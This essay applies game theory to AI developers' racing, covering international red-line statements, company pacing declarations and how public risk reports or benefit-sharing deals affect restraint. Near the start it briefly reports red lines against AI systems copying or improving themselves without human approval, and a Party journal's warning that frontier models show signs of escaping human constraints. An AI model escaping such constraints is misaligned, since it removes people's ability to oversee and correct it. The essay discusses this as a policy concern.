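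Chinese scientists have been signing warnings about AI for years. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment as the American company heads, which may be true of Chinese executives. But Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have met Western researchers, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify.

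The red line on self-improvement is similar to the hardest agreement Amodei proposed two years later, so scientists from both countries had already accepted the principle in public. But these scientists don't decide how fast Chinese companies train their models.

Jie Tang, an individual signatory of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is closer to those decisions. He founded Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations support the call, which was launched at the United Nations in September 2025. American developers can see from Tang's signature that at least one Chinese competitor has publicly accepted that some AI risks call for international limits, but they can't infer from it whether Z.ai would train its next model more slowly.

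In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. It is better evidence of what some people in the Party believe than a speech to a foreign audience would be, because *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials. American developers have reason to be suspicious of the essay, since China would gain if they slowed down, but warning Party officials would be a roundabout way to mislead Americans.

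The essay falls well short of a promise. An American developer might be 90 percent sure that it reflects real concern, 80 percent sure that such concern would lead the Chinese government to favor restraint, and 90 percent sure that Chinese companies would then comply. Multiplying these gives about a 65 percent chance of Chinese restraint, which would justify American restraint at a danger of 0.3 but not at 0.25. The Chinese government would also have to know that Americans had read the essay and taken it seriously. Unlike a joint statement, an article in a Chinese journal can't establish that by itself.

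### Do the declarations serve the companies that sign them?

Critics on the left and right think the company heads are protecting their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that every proposal in his essay would benefit the company. For example, Amodei wants the government to require other companies to do the kind of testing Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects voluntary oversight to fail, as Enron's auditor did, unless a government backs it.

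There is good reason to discount what the companies say about the danger, because they may benefit from a joint slowdown in other ways. In the two-developer game, suppose that slowing down together also protects the developers from new competitors, which is worth 3 to each. At a danger of 0.1, mutual restraint is then worth 9 to each, more than the 8 that a lone racer gets. The developers would be willing to slow down together even though the danger alone would not justify it, and they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger in public.

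But the same self-interest makes their promises to each other easier to believe. If Anthropic would profit from an orderly slowdown, a rival can believe its promise to slow down without knowing whether it is sincere about extinction. Customers and smaller competitors have the most reason to worry, because the slowdown would hurt them. So self-interest can make a company's declaration weaker evidence of danger but stronger evidence of what the company will do.

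In a post that Berkowitz quotes, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their calls would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. But some sincere companies would fail this test too, because a developer that fully believes in the danger may still race if it doubts its rival. Slowing down unilaterally would be good evidence of sincerity, but refusing to do so is weak evidence against it.

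A second complaint is that warnings of doom advertise the product. A company that says it fears its AI could take over the internet is also telling investors that the AI is powerful. Some executives may well have benefited from this in the past. In September 2026, however, the warnings came with a plan to grow more slowly, and Martin notes that AI stocks fell that week. Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He acknowledged that the shift toward safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Stocks can fall in a given week for many reasons, and a company can have other reasons to postpone a listing. But if the warnings worked as advertising, investors should have been pleased, and they were not. Advertising also can't explain why scientists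 with nothing to sell have signed similar warnings.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call isn't binding. Charness's experiment showed that a promise in a stag hunt can work without being binding, but its participants promised one of two clearly defined actions, so their partners knew exactly what to expect. The Paris Call, as Stanciuc notes, sets no shared limits on risk.

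"Pacing" is not defined in that way. Berkowitz wondered in September whether the company heads agreed on what "slow" meant. If OpenAI cut its rate of progress by a tenth and Anthropic had expected a cut of half, both could claim to have kept their word, and each might accuse the other of racing. A declaration could avoid this, even without penalties, by naming an action everyone can recognize, such as not starting any training run above a certain size before an agreed date.

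## When does public information leave every player worse off?

A declaration precise enough to reveal how dangerous racing is would give every developer better information. Free information provably never hurts someone who decides alone, but it can hurt rivals, who may handle a danger well only while neither of them knows how large it is.

### Free information and the lone decision-maker

A person who learns something for free can still act as they would have without it, so the chance to learn can't lower their expected payoff. I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

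The statistician David Blackwell used the same idea to rank sources of information. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person could achieve with the first any expected losses they could achieve with the second. This holds whenever someone who had seen the first experiment's result could imitate the second's by adding random noise. Other statisticians proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

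A developer with no rival might get 6 from restraint and 10 − 20q from racing, where the danger level q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. If the developer can't learn q, it restrains and gets 6, because racing is worth only 2 at the average danger of 0.4. If it learns q, it races when q is 0 and restrains when q is 0.8, for an average of 8, so the information is worth 2.

A developer with a rival can still ignore the news, but it can't make the rival ignore it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that all players react when the information in a game changes, if only because they expect the others to. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) shows in a three-person model that public information hurts a player only when the other two sharing it hurts her.

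*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes a card game in which showing both players the card leaves them both worse off. The card is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses its color aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2. If they name different colors, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite color from the first, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true color and each gets $2.

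### News that ends restraint

Suppose the developer has a rival again and the danger is still equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. If neither developer knows which it is, both face an average danger of 0.4. The required confidence is then 0.375, so mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, with a payoff of 6 for each developer.

Suppose a scientific panel publishes the true level of danger. If it is 0.8, both developers continue to restrain themselves and each gets 6. If it is 0, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets 4. Before the panel reports, each developer expects 5 on average, which is 1 less than it would get without the report. The same news raises the expected payoff of a developer with no rival by 2.

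Both developers lose because uncertainty had kept them from racing in the safe case. Racing against a rival that restrains gains a developer 4 − 20q, which is 4 when the danger q is 0 and −12 when it is 0.8. A developer that doesn't know the danger expects to lose 4 by racing. Once the panel has published, restraint has to be worthwhile in each case separately, and in the safe case it isn't. *Relational Communication* (2019) finds the same mechanism in a model of a continuing relationship, and cites Bergemann and Morris for the general point that more information can leave fewer equilibria by adding conditions they must satisfy. Public information also weakens cooperation in that model by improving the worst equilibrium, which gives the players less to fear from a breakdown.

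Other cooperative efforts have the same weakness. Teoh (1997), in *Information Disclosure and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, shows that the prospect of more disclosure can reduce expected contributions to a common project enough to make every contributor worse off in advance. (News can also hurt by arriving before people have insured one another against it, or by carrying too much weight with those who hear it, but neither is happening here.)

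However, "every player" means only the two developers. Publication causes no catastrophes in this example, because the developers race only when racing is harmless, and their customers might welcome the extra speed.

The developers would also find it hard to stay ignorant. Suppose each can investigate the danger without lowering its payoff. If only one investigates, it races in the safe case and gets 10, and restrains in the dangerous case and gets 6, for an average of 8. The other's best choice is still to restrain, but it averages only 3.

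| | Rival doesn't investigate | Rival investigates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer doesn't investigate** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **Developer investigates** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each developer does better by investigating, whatever its rival does, so the decision to investigate is a prisoner's dilemma too. A panel that kept quiet would preserve the payoff of 6 only if the developers could not find out for themselves.

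### News that makes restraint possible

With different odds, publication helps. Suppose the danger is 0 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.1, so developers that know only the odds will race. Each expects a payoff of 2.6, and the chance of catastrophe is one in ten.

If the panel publishes the truth, the developers still race in the safe case and get 4. In the dangerous case, there is now an equilibrium in which both restrain, and it gives them 6 instead of the −3 they would get from racing. If they do restrain, their average rises to 4.4 and the chance of catastrophe falls to zero.

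Whether publication helps or hurts the developers depends on what they would have done without the news. If they would have raced, publication can't hurt them in this game. At worst they race anyway, and whenever the news leads both to restrain, they get 6, which is more than they get from mutual racing at any level of danger. If they would have restrained, they were already getting the best result they can share, so publication can't help them.

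In the first example, the panel's report can therefore either help or harm the developers. At an average danger of 0.4, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of −1.6. Two developers who race because they mistrust each other could gain a great deal from the report. If it put the danger at 0.8, each would need to be only about 6 percent confident of the other's restraint to prefer restraint too. If that finding stopped them racing, their average payoff would rise to 5.

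The AI industry in 2026 looks more like the second example. Its leading companies are already racing, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* complained, so there is little restraint for good news to undo. If the companies managed to slow down together, a reassuring report could then leave them worse off.

### When only one developer knows

Information that reaches only one developer can do more harm than publication, and the harm depends on whether the other developer knows that the first is informed. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.35. The average is 0.225, so two uninformed developers can both restrain and get 6 each, although each needs to be about 86 percent confident that the other will restrain. The table assumes that developers restrain whenever mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

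| Who knows the danger | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | 6 | 6 |
| A, and B doesn't suspect it | 7 | 2.5 |
| A, and B knows that A knows | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both | 4.3 | 4.3 |

If A learns the truth in secret, B keeps restraining. A races if the danger is 0.1 and gets 8, and restrains if it is 0.35 and gets 6.

If B knows that A is informed, B can predict that A will race when the danger is 0.1. Even if A restrains at 0.35, restraint is worth 2.5 to B on average and racing is worth 2.8, so B races. A can work this out and races as well, even at 0.35. Racing is now the only equilibrium, and the chance of catastrophe is 22.5 percent. If B also knew the level of danger, both could restrain at 0.35, which would cut that chance to 5 percent.

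The card game works much the same way. If the first player peeks at the card unnoticed, he names its color and wins $6. If the second player knows about the peek, she copies his guess, and each gets $2.

*The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) argues that saying A's information hurt A compares equilibria of two different games, because B's knowledge about A has changed along with A's knowledge of the danger. It argues for treating the two situations as parts of one larger game, and proves that a player can't then be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves. In the table, this is the move from 6 to 7. The harm does come from what B knows, but the result offers little protection to real developers, because a company that employs a well-known safety team and publishes its test methods can't learn about the danger in secret.

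Even when both players know who is informed, the better-informed player may earn less than the other. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) gives an example in which two players each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each gets v. A player who invests alone gets v − 1, and a player who doesn't invest gets nothing. The value v is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. The first player sees v exactly, while the second gets a "good" or "bad" signal about it. The signal is always bad when v is −1, always good when v is 2, and equally likely to be either when v is 0.75.

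In the only equilibrium, the second player invests when her signal is good, and the first invests unless v is −1. The two players do as well as each other when v is −1 or 2. When v is 0.75, the first player expects 0.25 and the second expects 0.375, because he risks investing alone, which she never does. He knows everything about the investment but can't see the signal that determines whether she invests. A laboratory with excellent tests could be in a similar position if its rival relied on crude ones.

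### Games in which information always helps

More information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove this for a broad class of such games. A player's equilibrium payoff in these games is the most they can guarantee themselves against any opponent, and someone who learns more can guarantee at least as much as before. News that reaches both sides may still hurt one of them but can't hurt both.

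Public information also can't hurt players with identical interests if they can agree on the best plan, because they are in effect a single decision-maker. If the two developers merged, for example, the merged company would always restrain, since no other combination of choices gives the pair more than 12 in total. News that hurts everyone therefore requires players who have some interests in common and some in conflict. It can occur even when everyone within each company has the same interests. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) includes an example in which better information hurts every member of two competing teams.

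Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001) give a more general condition in *Positive value of information in games*. Suppose that, with the better information, one set of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other the game allows. Then some equilibrium gives those payoffs, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more.

The two-developer game meets this condition if everyone knows that the danger is at least 0.2. A lone racer then gets at most 6, so nobody can do better than under mutual restraint. The condition fails if the danger might be lower, because a developer could then gain at its rival's expense. Information can still help when the condition fails, as in the example where publication raised the average from 2.6 to 4.4. Bassan and colleagues prove only that if no single result in a range of possible payoffs is best for everyone, some game with payoffs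 in that range has a player who prefers an equilibrium with less information.

The theorem also compares the equilibrium outcomes that are possible rather than those that are likely. Suppose the danger is 0.21 or 0.59 with equal probability. Uninformed developers face an average danger of 0.4, at which restraint is risk-dominant, so they would probably restrain and get 6. If they learn that the danger is 0.21, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but each now needs to be 94 percent confident that the other will restrain. If they lack that confidence and race, they get 1.06, and their average payoff over both cases drops to about 3.5. Reassuring news can therefore lower the developers' average payoff even when the game remains a stag hunt.

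The effect of public information depends on other features of a race as well as the danger. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015), in *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests*, study contests in which players spend effort to win a prize. They measure how sharply the cost of effort curves upward. If this curvature increases with effort, public information never makes the players worse off, and if it decreases, public information never makes them better off. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) had earlier found that public information helps two competing firms in some kinds of industries and hurts them in others. Nobody has measured the corresponding curve for AI development, so even with a perfect estimate of the danger, we would not know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

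### Telling part of the truth

A panel can publish only part of what it knows. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), by Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, models an informed outsider, the "maven", who does not play the game but can choose what to tell the players. They ask which outcomes the maven can bring about as the only equilibrium.

In the two-developer game, mutual racing is an equilibrium whatever the developers have heard, unless catastrophe is certain. A maven therefore can't guarantee restraint, and information can at most make it possible and easier to trust. But when the danger is 0.1 or 0.35, a maven can guarantee a race by openly briefing only A, which leaves racing as the only equilibrium.

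A panel can still do better with a well-designed alarm than by revealing the exact danger. In the earlier example, the danger is 0 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. The alarm always sounds when the danger is 0.5, and it sounds one time in eight when the danger is 0. Both developers know this rule.

1. The alarm sounds in a dangerous case with probability 0.2 and in a safe case with probability 0.8/8 = 0.1, so it sounds with probability 0.3.
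2. When it sounds, the chance that the case is dangerous is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. The average danger is then 1/3 and the required confidence is one half. If both developers restrain, each gets 6.
3. When it is silent, which happens with probability 0.7, the danger is certainly 0. Both race and get 4.
4. The average is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6, compared with 4.4 from full disclosure and 2.6 from silence.

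All of the extra payoff comes from the false alarms. Each one gives the developers a payoff of 6 in a safe case where they would otherwise have competed and received 4. The panel can't add many more, because each false alarm lowers the average danger after an alarm. A developer with no idea what its rival will do would be willing to restrain only if the false-alarm rate were no higher than one in eight. At three in eight, the average payoff could reach 5, but the average danger after an alarm would be only 0.2, and each developer would have to be certain that the other would restrain.

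Telling the players different things can also increase their total payoff. *Sending Information to Interactive Receivers Playing a Generalized Prisoners' Dilemma* (Eliaz and Serrano, 2010) describes a game with three actions and three equally likely states. In each state, a different action is the selfish one, which is best for a player whatever the other does. If both players know the state, both act selfishly and get nothing. Both do better if neither knows it, because they can then settle on the same action, which pays each of them 3, 1 or 0 depending on the state. This averages 4/3 each, or 8/3 in total.

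A planner who wants to maximize the players' total payoff can raise it to 3 by telling one player whether the third state has occurred and telling the other nothing. But the informed player then averages 2 and the uninformed player only 1, which is less than either player got when the planner stayed silent. In the two-developer game, by contrast, both developers gain from the false alarm.

### Why such an alarm is hard to keep credible

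The alarm works only if the panel sticks to its rule after seeing the evidence. Suppose the panel cares about the developers' payoffs and finds that a system is safe. Sounding the alarm would give each developer 6 instead of 4, so the panel is tempted to sound it in every safe case. Developers that expected this would learn nothing from an alarm. They would face the original average of 0.1, race, and return to a payoff of 2.6.

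They also could not easily check whether the panel was keeping to its rule. In ten independent assessments, a false-alarm rate of one in eight would produce three alarms on average, and a rate of one in four would produce four. Ten assessments are too few to distinguish these rates, but the higher one would lower the average danger after an alarm from 1/3 to 1/4 and raise the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.75. The rule's effect also depends on the starting odds. If the developers put the probability of a dangerous case at 0.15 instead of 0.2, the average danger after an alarm would be about 0.29, and a developer unsure of its rival would race.

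The problem remains even if the panel cannot lie. Suppose it must truthfully say "safe", "dangerous" or "it could be either", and chooses its answer after seeing the evidence. In a dangerous case it says "dangerous", because that lets the developers show restraint. The developers therefore take "it could be either" to mean that the case is safe. The result is full disclosure and an average of 4.4.

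The planner in Eliaz and Serrano's model also can't lie or commit to a rule in advance, but it can be vague. They find that if the planner always gains when either player cooperates more, no equilibrium reveals anything. The planner can reveal something under different assumptions, including that it wants the players' actions as far apart as possible whenever they don't fully cooperate, but it must then treat the two players differently. So a planner without a binding rule may reveal everything or nothing, depending on the game, and either way it doesn't get the carefully measured vagueness of the alarm.

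A crude test could serve as a commitment. If the only available test flagged every dangerous system and one safe system in eight, a panel could publish the raw result without knowing which alarms were false. But each developer would have a reason to retest its system secretly after an alarm. It could race in the one case in three where the system was safe, which would raise its expected payoff from 6 to about 7.3 and cut its rival's to 4. To prevent this, the panel would have to keep both developers from learning more about the safety of their own systems, which in practice would mean asking them to do less safety research.

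## Can a public signal carry too much weight?

A developer with good evidence of its own may still follow a less accurate public report because it expects its rivals to do so. If all developers do this, they may end up further from the truth than if nobody had published the report. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this can happen even when everyone is rational. Economists call the game they modelled a beauty contest, after Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

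### A game of matching the truth and each other

The two-developer game offers only two choices, but here players choose from a continuous scale. Suppose many AI companies each decide how long to test a model before releasing it. The right length depends on how dangerous the models are. But a company that tests for much longer than its competitors loses customers, and one that tests for much less attracts blame. Each company gives a weight of r to matching the others' testing time and 1 − r to matching the right length.

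Everyone sees a public signal about the right length, with precision a, and each company also has a private signal with precision b. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so quadrupling the precision halves the typical error. All the errors are independent.

A company that cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). But the public signal is also the best clue to what the others will do, because they have all seen it. Suppose the others give it a weight of w. A company that wants to match them partly will then give it a weight of (1 − rw) × a/(a + b) + rw. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal w, which gives

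w = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

The private signal gets the rest. The more the companies care about matching each other, the less they use their own evidence.

Morris and Shin assume that matching is a zero-sum contest, in which those who guess the others' choices well gain what the rest lose. These gains and losses cancel out across the group, so welfare is minus the average squared distance from the truth:

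W = −[w²/a + (1 − w)²/b] = −[a + b(1 − r)²] / [a + b(1 − r)]².

Differentiating welfare with respect to a shows that a more precise public signal lowers welfare when a is below b(1 − r)(2r − 1). This can happen only if r is above one half. The table shows the results when r is 0.75 and b is 1.

| Public precision a | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight in equilibrium | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
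| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.68 |

When the public signal is one-eighth as precise as a private one (a = 0.125), companies that weighted it by its accuracy would raise welfare to −0.89, from −1 without the signal. In equilibrium they give it three times that weight, and welfare falls to −1.33. The public signal must be at least half as precise as a private one for the companies to do as well as they would without it.

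If the companies had no private evidence, a more precise public signal would always help. The harm comes from neglecting private evidence, and Morris and Shin point out that players who expect to neglect it also have less reason to gather it. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

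### How bad would the signal have to be?

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result mostly supports openness by central banks, though many readers had taken it as a case against. The expression (1 − r)(2r − 1) is at most one eighth, when r is 0.75, so extra precision can do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as each player's private signal. Publishing a signal is also better than publishing nothing whenever a exceeds b(2r − 1). This threshold is always less than b, so a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with all its analysts, would know so much less than a single trader.

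Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply with the same title, accepted these conclusions but added two qualifications. One is that the second threshold is high when players care mostly about matching each other. If r is 0.95, a public signal must be 90 percent as precise as the private ones to be better than no public signal.

The other is that public and private signals may share errors, as they would if both reflected a flawed conventional wisdom. In their example, r is 0.5 and a central bank has two sources, one of which contains an error that also affects the players' private signals. If both sources are equally accurate, combining them halves the variance of the bank's error. Yet welfare is about −0.39 when the bank publishes the combined estimate and −0.35 when it publishes only the independent source. Publishing the combined estimate is still better than publishing nothing, which gives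 −0.5. An expert panel and the companies it advises could be in this position if they all relied on the same safety benchmarks.

Svensson's bound also assumes that harm depends on how far each player's choice is from the truth. If the danger depends instead on the industry's average behavior, a public signal can do harm at a much higher precision than the bound implies. Suppose ten companies each have a private signal with a precision of 1, and r is 0.75. Without a public signal, their private errors largely cancel, and the squared error of their average choice is 0.1. Adding a public signal of the same precision raises it to 0.64, because the public signal's error moves every company's choice in the same direction. Morris and Shin discuss this version but caution that real private signals often share errors, in which case averaging removes less of the error.

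### When matching each other has value

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, explain when more precise public information does harm by comparing how much players want to coordinate with how much coordination would be best for the group. In Morris and Shin's model, a more precise public signal is harmful because players give coordination a weight of r, even though its value to the group is zero.

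Angeletos and Pavan also describe a game in which players lose by being far from the average choice, and nobody gains from their loss. The players behave as before, but the weight they give the public signal is now best for the group. With r at 0.75 and b at 1, a public signal with a precision of 0.125 now raises welfare from −1 to −0.67. In another of their examples, each firm's investment makes investment more profitable for the others. Firms in that example coordinate too little, and better public information always helps.

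Angeletos, Iovino and La'O reach a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information* (2011). In their model, public information about technology and consumers' preferences helps no matter how strongly firms' decisions depend on one another. Information about changes in monopoly power can do harm, because firms react to them in ways that are bad for the economy even when everyone is fully informed. The two-developer game has the same problem below a danger level of 0.2, where fully informed developers race.

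Coordination also benefits the group in the two-developer game, but only when both developers show restraint. At a danger level of 0.25, two restrainers get a combined payoff of 12, while one restrainer and one racer get 2.5. Two racers get only 1, so the pair does worse when both race than when only one does.

A public report can therefore help the developers even if it makes them ignore better evidence. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. Each developer has a private test that is right 75 percent of the time, and a public report is right 70 percent of the time. The errors in the tests and the report are independent. As before, assume developers restrain whenever an equilibrium allows it.

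| | No report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer restrains | Its own test shows danger | The report shows danger |
| Average payoff | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 13.4% | 9.5% |

With the report, the developers ignore their own tests. A developer whose test shows danger still races after a reassuring report, because it is only 53 percent sure that its rival's test also shows danger. After an alarming report, even a developer with a reassuring test puts the average danger at 0.23 and can hold back if its rival will.

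The developers still gain on average, because the report lets them restrain together. Its false alarms also help them by preventing a race when the danger is 0.1. They lose when the danger is 0.4 and the report says 0.1, which happens 15 percent of the time. Both then race and get −1.6, whereas without the report they would average 2.9 at that level of danger.

### How people weight public signals

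*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) tested the model on 288 people in Strasbourg, who played in pairs. Each player saw a private number and a shared one, both within 10 of an unknown true value. The two were equally accurate, so a player who cared only about estimating the true value would give each a weight of one half.

| Weight on matching the partner (r) | Predicted weight on the public number | Average weight observed |
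|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.51–0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67–0.82 |

Players gave extra weight to the public number when they wanted to match each other, but less than the theory predicts. Cornand and Heinemann find that this is close to what people would do if they thought only two steps ahead. Such players assume that the others weight the two signals by accuracy alone, and choose the best response to that. If everyone reasons this way, a more precise public signal always raises welfare in Morris and Shin's model. With r at 0.75 and public precision at 0.125, for example, welfare would be about −0.94 instead of the −1.33 that the theory predicts.

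A public number was very valuable when matching was the only aim. In some sessions, pairs with only private numbers averaged 10 points out of a possible 100. When they later saw a public number as well, they averaged 88, though by then they had more practice.

These reassuring results come from experiments in which the public signals were as accurate as the private ones. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, varied the accuracy of the public signal with 108 participants in Lyon. In one condition, the public number could be off by up to 20 and the private one by up to 10. With r at 0.5, players gave the public number an average weight of 0.48, compared with a predicted weight of about 0.17. With r at 0.85, they gave it 0.61, compared with a predicted 0.41 or so. They gave it too much weight even when asked only to estimate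 the true value.

So people give a poor public signal too much weight, which is the mistake that matters most here. If a player gave the public number a constant weight of 0.48, their average squared distance from the truth would be 19 percent greater than if they had ignored it. Equilibrium theory predicts no such harm for a signal of that quality when r is 0.5. Baeriswyl and Cornand note that Dale and Morgan also found in 2012 that people rely too much on inaccurate public signals.

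### Leaders and followers

Angeletos and Pavan's players all care equally about matching everyone else. If some players matter more than others, public information can reduce welfare even when welfare includes the full loss from failing to coordinate. Kota Murayama's *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* illustrates this with three people, who could stand for a small AI company and two leading laboratories. The small company wants to match the truth and, to some extent, one of the laboratories. The laboratories mainly want to match each other.

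The laboratories react strongly to a public signal, and its errors pull them away from the truth, so the small company can't stay close to both the truth and the laboratory it follows. For example, suppose the public signal is one ninth as precise as the private ones, the small company puts a weight of 0.2 on matching its laboratory, and the laboratories put a weight of 0.95 on matching each other. The signal then leaves the small company worse off. In this example, harm is possible only if the public signal is less than about a quarter as precise as the private ones.

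Total welfare can also fall if a few closely connected leaders have many followers. A follower may then withhold useful evidence for fear that the leaders would overreact to it. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) finds a related problem on online platforms, where connecting every user to every other can lower welfare without making any signal less accurate.

### When could a consensus report on AI risk mislead?

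The risk is greatest when a consensus report is much less accurate than the evidence companies already have, and companies follow it anyway because they expect others to. A report could easily be that inaccurate about a particular new model. It would be one eighth as precise as a laboratory's own tests if its typical error were about 2.8 times as large. The laboratory can examine the model directly, while the panel writing the report may be describing systems that are months old. But a single laboratory may know little more than the panel about the overall probability of catastrophe, so a report on that question is less likely to displace better evidence.

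Nobody has measured how much AI companies care about matching one another, so it is unclear whether r is above one half. Governments might converge on a report more readily than companies, because officials can defend following a consensus more easily than departing from it. A prominent probability would give them a number to converge on. The International AI Safety Report doesn't give one, which makes it harder for developers to coordinate but also gives them less reason to drop their own estimates for a doubtful number.

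A widely followed report could also weaken the evidence for its next edition. If laboratories expect to base their safeguards on the consensus regardless of what their own tests show, they have less reason to run those tests, and the panel will have fewer results to draw on.

Morris and Shin's measure of welfare also treats too much caution and too little as equally bad. In AI development, testing for two months too long costs money, but stopping two months too early could contribute to a catastrophe. A report that wrongly reassures everyone is therefore more dangerous than one that wrongly alarms them, especially if it leads laboratories to set aside worrying results of their own.

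## How does the Hirshleifer effect bear on benefit-sharing between AI developers?

Two AI developers with equal chances of winning a fortune might sign a benefit-sharing agreement, in which whoever wins gives the other a share. If a reliable forecast reveals the winner before they sign, the winner no longer has a selfish reason to sign. The fortune is as large as before, but the developers have lost the chance to insure each other against losing, a loss economists call the Hirshleifer effect.

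### Hirshleifer's argument

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines people who own corn and trade claims to next year's supply, which nobody can change. In his first example everyone is identical, and each person will have 200 units with probability 0.6 or 80 units with probability 0.4. Someone who secretly learned the outcome could profit by trading at the old prices, and could profit even more by publicizing the news after trading. But if everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and people end up with the corn they would have had anyway. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay to be the only one to have it.

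A public forecast does harm when people's prospects differ. Suppose some people will have plenty of corn if the year is wet, and others will have plenty if it is dry. They can insure each other by trading claims to corn before the weather is known. If rain is forecast before they trade, the first group becomes richer and the second can no longer buy protection. Since nobody knows in advance what the forecast will be, people who dislike risk would pay the forecaster to keep quiet. The forecast does no such harm if they have already traded.

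Hirshleifer adds that the result can change when people produce goods as well as trade them. A forecast may help them choose what to plant, and that gain can outweigh the lost insurance.

### A prize of 100

Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and each values a sum of money at its square root, so the first 50 is worth more to it than the next 50. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree to split the prize equally, each is certain to receive 50, which is worth √50, or about 7.07.

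Now suppose a public evaluation shows for certain who will win before the developers sign. The leader is sure of a payoff of 10 and refuses to share, while the laggard is sure of 0 and has nothing to offer. Before the evaluation, each developer's average payoff is therefore back to 5. A guaranteed 25 would also give a payoff of 5, so each developer would have given up as much as half of its 50 to delay the evaluation until they had signed.

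Less conclusive news does less damage. If the leader's chance of winning is p, it accepts no guaranteed sum below 100p², and the laggard will let it have at most 100(2p − p²). The table assumes they settle halfway between these limits.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Most the laggard concedes | Average payoff, viewed from before the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 7.07 |
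| 70% | 49 | 91 | 6.92 |
| 90% | 81 | 99 | 6.32 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 5 |

A developer with a 70 percent chance of winning the race can still make a benefit-sharing deal almost as valuable as one between equally matched developers. Most of the loss in value comes when the outcome is nearly certain.

Secret knowledge can prevent a deal too. If A alone learns who will win, it will propose an equal split only when it is going to lose. If B knows that A is informed, B will take the proposal as a sign that B is going to win, and refuse.

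### Sharing also changes the race

Benefit-sharing can make developers less eager to race, even if they don't mind risk. Suppose the developers in the two-developer game with no danger sign a binding agreement that a lone racer will pay t to the developer that restrains. If the rival restrains, racing yields 10 − t instead of 10, and restraint still yields 6. If the rival races, restraint yields t instead of 0, and racing still yields 4. When t is above 4, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so both developers restrain and get 6, and neither has to pay.

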